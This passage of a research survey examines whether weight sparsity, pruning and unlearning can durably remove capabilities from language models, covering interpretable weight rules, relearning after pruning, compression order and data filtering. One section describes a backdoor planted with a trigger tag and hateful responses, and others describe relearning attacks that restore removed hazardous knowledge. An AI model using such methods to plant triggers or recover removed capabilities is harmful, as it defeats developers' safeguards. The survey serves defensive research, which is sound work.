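If a rule is right, restoring the zeroed weight only where the rule applies should undo the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should have no effect. Suppose that zeroing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, which recovers 75% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0003, which recovers 25%. The rule's score is the smaller of the first percentage and 100% minus the second. Here both are 75%, which is just enough to pass. A rule also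 fails if it applies to more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights with a passing rule. The last column counts only rules that passed reliably across ten further samples of text. Pythia-70m is a small, ordinary language model.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
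|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, up to 20–30% of the weights with a large effect on the loss had a rule that held up on new text, compared with 0–3% in the dense models. The dense figure is based on few weights, because hardly any single weight in a dense model has a large effect, and the Pythia sample contained none. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models studied stayed in the same order.

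One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters only at the words "import" and "from". Its rule recovers all of the effect and the opposite rule recovers none, so deleting that weight would have almost no net effect on other text. This is a measured case of a harmless deletion, but the weight has a very narrow function. Most of the rules concern one token or its immediate neighbours. They describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and the sample covered only the feed-forward layers. A list of such rules would probably not reveal that a model could write malware, because that skill would depend on many weights whose individual rules seemed harmless.

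### From readable to removable

No one appears to have published an experiment that removes an unwanted capability from a weight-sparse language model and measures what else the model loses. Whether readable weights make it possible to remove capabilities is therefore untested, though two experiments come close to testing it.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million weights to write steps of simple logical proofs. Some tasks needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Others combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from the same facts. They identified the components that a sparse model used for a combined task but not for the matching single-rule tasks. Switching these off reduced accuracy on the combined task but largely preserved it on the single-rule tasks. The experiment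 removed a skill selectively and checked for side effects, but the skill was one the model was meant to have, the model could only write proofs, and the check covered only closely related tasks.

Their other results make it harder to say which components to delete. Circuits from a dense model and a 75% sparse one had few connections in common, and the overlap was sometimes close to chance. The overlap between the most important attention heads looked high, but fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

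In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) removed an unwanted behaviour, but from dense models. They froze the original weights and trained a low-rank addition of the same general kind as SCALPEL's edit. In the version for Google's Gemma 2 2B, each addition computes 64 numbers for every token and keeps only the eight largest, so the sparsity is in the activations, not the weights. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag and a hateful response.

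The researchers compared prompts with and without the trigger and found a small set of these numbers that produced the backdoor. Setting them to zero removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the trigger. When the additions covered several layers, the model followed instructions about as well as one that had never seen the poisoned data. Without sparsity, the set made up at least half of the addition and was no more specific to the backdoor than a random set of the same size.

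This is good evidence that sparsity during training can make a planted behaviour easier to cut out. However, the backdoor was confined to the new parameters, and the researchers knew its trigger. A capability that a model learns from its main training data could be spread far more widely. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that components outside it may handle unusual cases. Those components could preserve part of a dangerous capability after a developer deletes its main circuit.

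### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. The training method also calculates gradients for every weight, including those at zero, and leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

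Better software could make sparse training more efficient, but Gao and colleagues argue that scattered sparsity can never be as efficient as dense computation, even on chips designed for it. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way or to use the method to explain one completely. In a forum comment, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

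They consider two other uses more realistic. Researchers could train a series of sparse models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger models. Researchers could also train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one on a narrow subject such as deception or refusal, with learned maps that translate between the activations of the two.

In an early test of these maps, Gao and colleagues changed the number that records the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and transferred the change to a dense one. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. Both edits changed activations while the model was running but left its weights unchanged. To remove a capability permanently, a developer would still have to change the dense model's weights, and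 the capability may share neurons with skills worth keeping.

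## Whether a removed capability returns

Developers and users often train a finished model further, so a removed capability has to stay missing during later training. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes two ways it can return. Someone may fine-tune the model on a small part of the forget set, deliberately or not, and recover the rest as well. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless data may also bring the capability back. Weights that are exactly zero give some protection against relearning, but how much depends on which weights they are.

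### One neuron

Consider a neuron that computes v·max(0, wx), where w is its incoming weight, v is its outgoing weight and there is no bias. Let e be the output minus the label, and let the loss be ½e². When the neuron is active, the gradients are

∂L/∂v = e · max(0, wx)

∂L/∂w = e · v · x

Suppose pruning sets a neuron's output weight v to zero but leaves its input weight w at 1, so the neuron still detects its input. Later training then includes the example x = 1 with label 1. The output is zero, so the error is −1 and the gradient for v is also −1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises v to 0.1. After that, w also has a nonzero gradient, and the output passes 0.9 after 15 steps in total.

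Plain gradient descent never reactivates a hidden neuron whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, whatever the data or step size, provided the activation function gives zero for an input of zero, as ReLU does. The gradient for the outgoing weights is zero because the neuron's activation is zero, and the gradient for the incoming weights and bias is zero because the outgoing weights are. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove this for ordinary feed-forward networks in *Stochastic Collapse*. They call the set of such weight settings an invariant set, because training on random batches cannot leave it. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) uses the same definition.

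Weight decay leaves these weights at zero, but momentum can move them because its running average may still include gradients from before the pruning. A developer who wants the neuron to stay dead should reset the optimiser after pruning.

Very small weights give much less protection than weights of exactly zero. If v and w both start at 0.001, the neuron's output starts at a millionth, but each training step at first multiplies both weights by about 1.1, and the output passes 0.9 after about 83 steps. This is a concern for the L1-penalised image classifiers of Jia and colleagues, who shrank the weights without setting them to exactly zero.

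Noise from random batches can slow or prevent this regrowth. Near zero, each step roughly multiplies the weights by a random factor. If the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, its average is 1.05. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so the weight shrinks in a typical run. Chen and colleagues show that this effect can pull neurons to zero even when the full training loss would push them away from it. Small steps and large batches weaken the effect, so someone trying to restore a capability can use them to avoid it.

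### Single weights, whole neurons and masks

Pruning a single weight between two working neurons is like setting only v to zero. The weight's gradient is the sending neuron's output times the error signal at the receiving neuron, so the weight can regrow as soon as doing so lowers the training loss. A group penalty on all of a neuron's weights avoids this by setting both the incoming and outgoing weights to zero. A penalty on only the outgoing weights leaves the detector in place.

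A fixed mask keeps individual pruned weights at zero by resetting them after every training step. But the mask is part of the training code, not the model, so anyone who has the weights can train without it. A mask can therefore protect against accidental relearning during the developer's own fine-tuning, but not against an attacker. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) reports that concepts pruned from image generators can return even without retraining, and that average accuracy on them rose from 8% to 54%.

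A network can relearn the task even if one neuron is permanently dead. In the example above, a second neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of zero would reach the same output in the same 15 steps. A large network has many neurons that already detect something close to what the task needs. The zeros keep some weights from taking part in relearning, but its speed depends on the weights that remain.

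### Relearning after pruning neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero. Finally, they retrained the pruned models on the same task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

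| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes through the data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

The pruned DistilBERT recovered almost completely in two passes through 14,987 sentences, or about 3,750 training steps. Lo and colleagues conclude that models quickly regain what pruning removes. But the original fine-tuning took only three passes through the same data, so the pruned model may have learned the task almost from scratch. To find out how much the surviving neurons helped, the researchers would have needed to compare it with a similarly pruned model that had never learned the task.

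In DistilGPT2, pruning the neurons ranked highest for place names did less damage than pruning random ones, so the ranking did not find the neurons the task needed most. The scores also cover all types of name, not only places.

Before DistilBERT was pruned, the neurons that responded most to place names were concentrated in its last layer. After retraining, they were concentrated two layers earlier. Neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to related words before. One that originally responded to words such as "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Palestinian" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues warn against inferring a firm link from these patterns, but the patterns are what we would expect if relearning starts from neurons that already partly represent the concept.

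### Models that never had the capability

Almost any network can learn a task from enough examples, so relearning alone does not prove that removal failed. A better test is whether the model relearns the task faster than a model that never had the capability learns it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with an improved form of gradient routing. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved some of its neurons and attention heads for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero during training, so the model learned to work without them. Articles with uncertain labels could change any weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

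They then fine-tuned this model and several others on biology text until each matched the baseline model's biology loss. One of the others had been modified with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal activations on the forget set.

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million |
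| Reserved weights set to zero | 92 million |

Setting the reserved weights to zero was as durable as never training on biology. This is the strongest evidence here that deleting weights can remove knowledge, but it worked because the researchers had kept most of the biology out of the other weights from the start. They had to choose the subject before training and label the articles, and the method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%.

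Unlearning a finished model usually has a less lasting effect. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) removed a tenth of a dataset from language models, then fine-tuned them on a random tenth of the removed data. It measured how readily the models completed an answer when given its start. A model trained only on the remaining data, the retain set, scored low throughout. Unlearned models recovered less when the optimiser updated each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry, and one of them stayed close to the retain-only model.

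*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that most methods fail because they mainly change a model's activations along the directions in which the activations vary most, and fine-tuning easily reverses these changes. Changes along directions with less variation last longer.

A low test score immediately after unlearning is a poor guide to how long the effect will last. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found on three language models that the methods with the best results before relearning showed the most recovery of forgotten material afterwards. It also shows how a relearning test can mislead. Gradient ascent had damaged one model so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Fine-tuning on the forgotten material raised accuracy on that material by 17 percentage points, but general accuracy also rose to 55%, so the training had partly repaired the damaged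 model. A relearning test should therefore also measure performance on retained tasks.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not contain it. A model retrained without that content should not show this effect, because it never learned the content.

None of these experiments removed a capability with a sparsity penalty. It is still unknown how well exact zeros from an L1 or group penalty would resist relearning.

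### Compression after unlearning

Developers often compress a model before releasing it, by pruning or quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Quantisation could undo unlearning by rounding away small changes. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the compressed model stores only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.5. Pruning can also undo small changes. In the example from Wang and colleagues, an invented author's name came back after pruning.

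Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, combined several unlearning and compression methods, applying them in both orders. The table shows results for Llama-3 8B. WMDP here is the average score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, and guessing gives 25% on both tests. Wanda is a pruning method that scores each weight by its size and the size of its inputs.

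| Procedure | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 62% |
| Prune 25% of weights with Wanda | 56% | 61% |
| RMU | 29% | 57% |
| RMU, then prune | 29% | 56% |
| Prune, then RMU | 32% | 57% |

Pruning a model after unlearning with RMU did not bring the hazardous knowledge back. Pruning alone did not remove that knowledge selectively. With 55% of the weights pruned, the model scored 36% on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, and 37% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. With 65% pruned, both scores were close to chance.

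The order mattered more in other combinations. With gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while preserving performance on other text, the order changed the final WMDP score by 17 percentage points for Wanda and by 22 for another pruning method, SparseGPT. Unlearning before pruning was better in both cases. With RMU and quantisation to four bits, the order changed the score by 18 points for one quantisation method, GPTQ, but by only 1 point for another, AWQ.

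Kolbeinsson and colleagues therefore advise unlearning before compression, although quantising first sometimes worked better when the unlearning method was gradient difference. When they also edited facts in the model, they recommended compressing early instead, but that order is better for the edits than for removal. Across two versions of the model, sequences that began with pruning ended with WMDP scores of 31% to 35%, compared with 26% to 28% for all the others.

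The sequences that began with pruning also kept slightly higher MMLU scores, at 55% to 59% compared with 54% to 55%. The same unlearning settings may have changed a pruned model less. A fair test of the order would require tuning the unlearning step separately for dense and pruned models.

### Forgetting the examples but keeping the skill

A capability can also seem to return when it was never removed. The results of Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, apply to any removal method judged by a model's answers, although they did not use pruning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on 21 tasks, each with two possible answers per question. They then trained it to forget each task using up to 1,000 of the training questions with randomly chosen answers.

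The model learned to give nearly random answers to those questions. The table shows its accuracy on new questions from the same tasks, where 50% means complete forgetting.

| Task | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 50% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 50% |
| Difficult science questions (ARC Challenge) | 50% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 69% |
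| Recognising toxic text (ToxiGen) | 77% |
| Easier science questions (ARC Easy) | 86% |

The model forgot the hard science questions but not the easy ones, so difficulty does not explain the pattern. Forgetting carried over to new questions somewhat more when the model had been less confident in its answers and when its activations varied less from question to question.

Zhang and colleagues report that training with 100 questions gave similar levels of forgetting overall, but the number of questions clearly mattered on some tasks. On BoolQ, the model still answered 77% of new questions correctly after being trained to forget with 100 examples.

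Training could also affect the wrong task. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions accurately but gave random answers about whether one sentence followed from another. Even on tasks where forgetting generalised, a simple linear classifier could recover the right answers from the model's internal activations, so the skill was still in the network although the model no longer used it to answer.

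Evidence that a capability has been removed should therefore include results on related tasks, a test of the internal activations, and results on new examples. The pruned models of Orgad and colleagues also did worse on new examples.

### The comparison with filtered data

Filtering the relevant material out of the training data provides a standard for judging methods that remove a capability after training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to prevent them from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked medical tokens in the training text. The most effective version, token removal, replaced these tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. The researchers compared this with removing whole documents.

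For the largest model, they report a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text with token removal and about a 30-fold slowdown with document filtering. They measured the slowdown in three steps:

1. Measure the filtered model's loss on medical text.
2. Estimate how much computation a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same loss.
3. Divide the computation used to train the filtered model by that amount.

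A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. It does not mean that relearning medicine would take 7,000 times as long. The unfiltered model would have about 21 million weights, since computation in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size. That is about a third the size of the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained, so the estimate probably extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

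The slowdown is a useful measure because it expresses the remaining ability as the amount of ordinary training needed to produce it. Two models can both score near chance on multiple-choice tests when one knows almost nothing and the other slightly more, but their losses may still differ. The same calculation would work for a pruned model if the developer had a series of unfiltered models to compare it with.

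For a pruned or unlearned model, however, the initial loss can exaggerate how much of the capability is gone. RMU gave a much higher medical loss than filtering, but the loss fell almost immediately when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the model on medical text. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many medical tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. A sparsity penalty would need to produce both a high initial loss on the removed subject and relearning as slow as in a model trained on filtered data.

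After training to refuse medical questions, the token-removal model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. A model may therefore need little knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse questions about it, so removing that knowledge is less of a risk to safety behaviour. Developers must still name the subject in advance to filter it.
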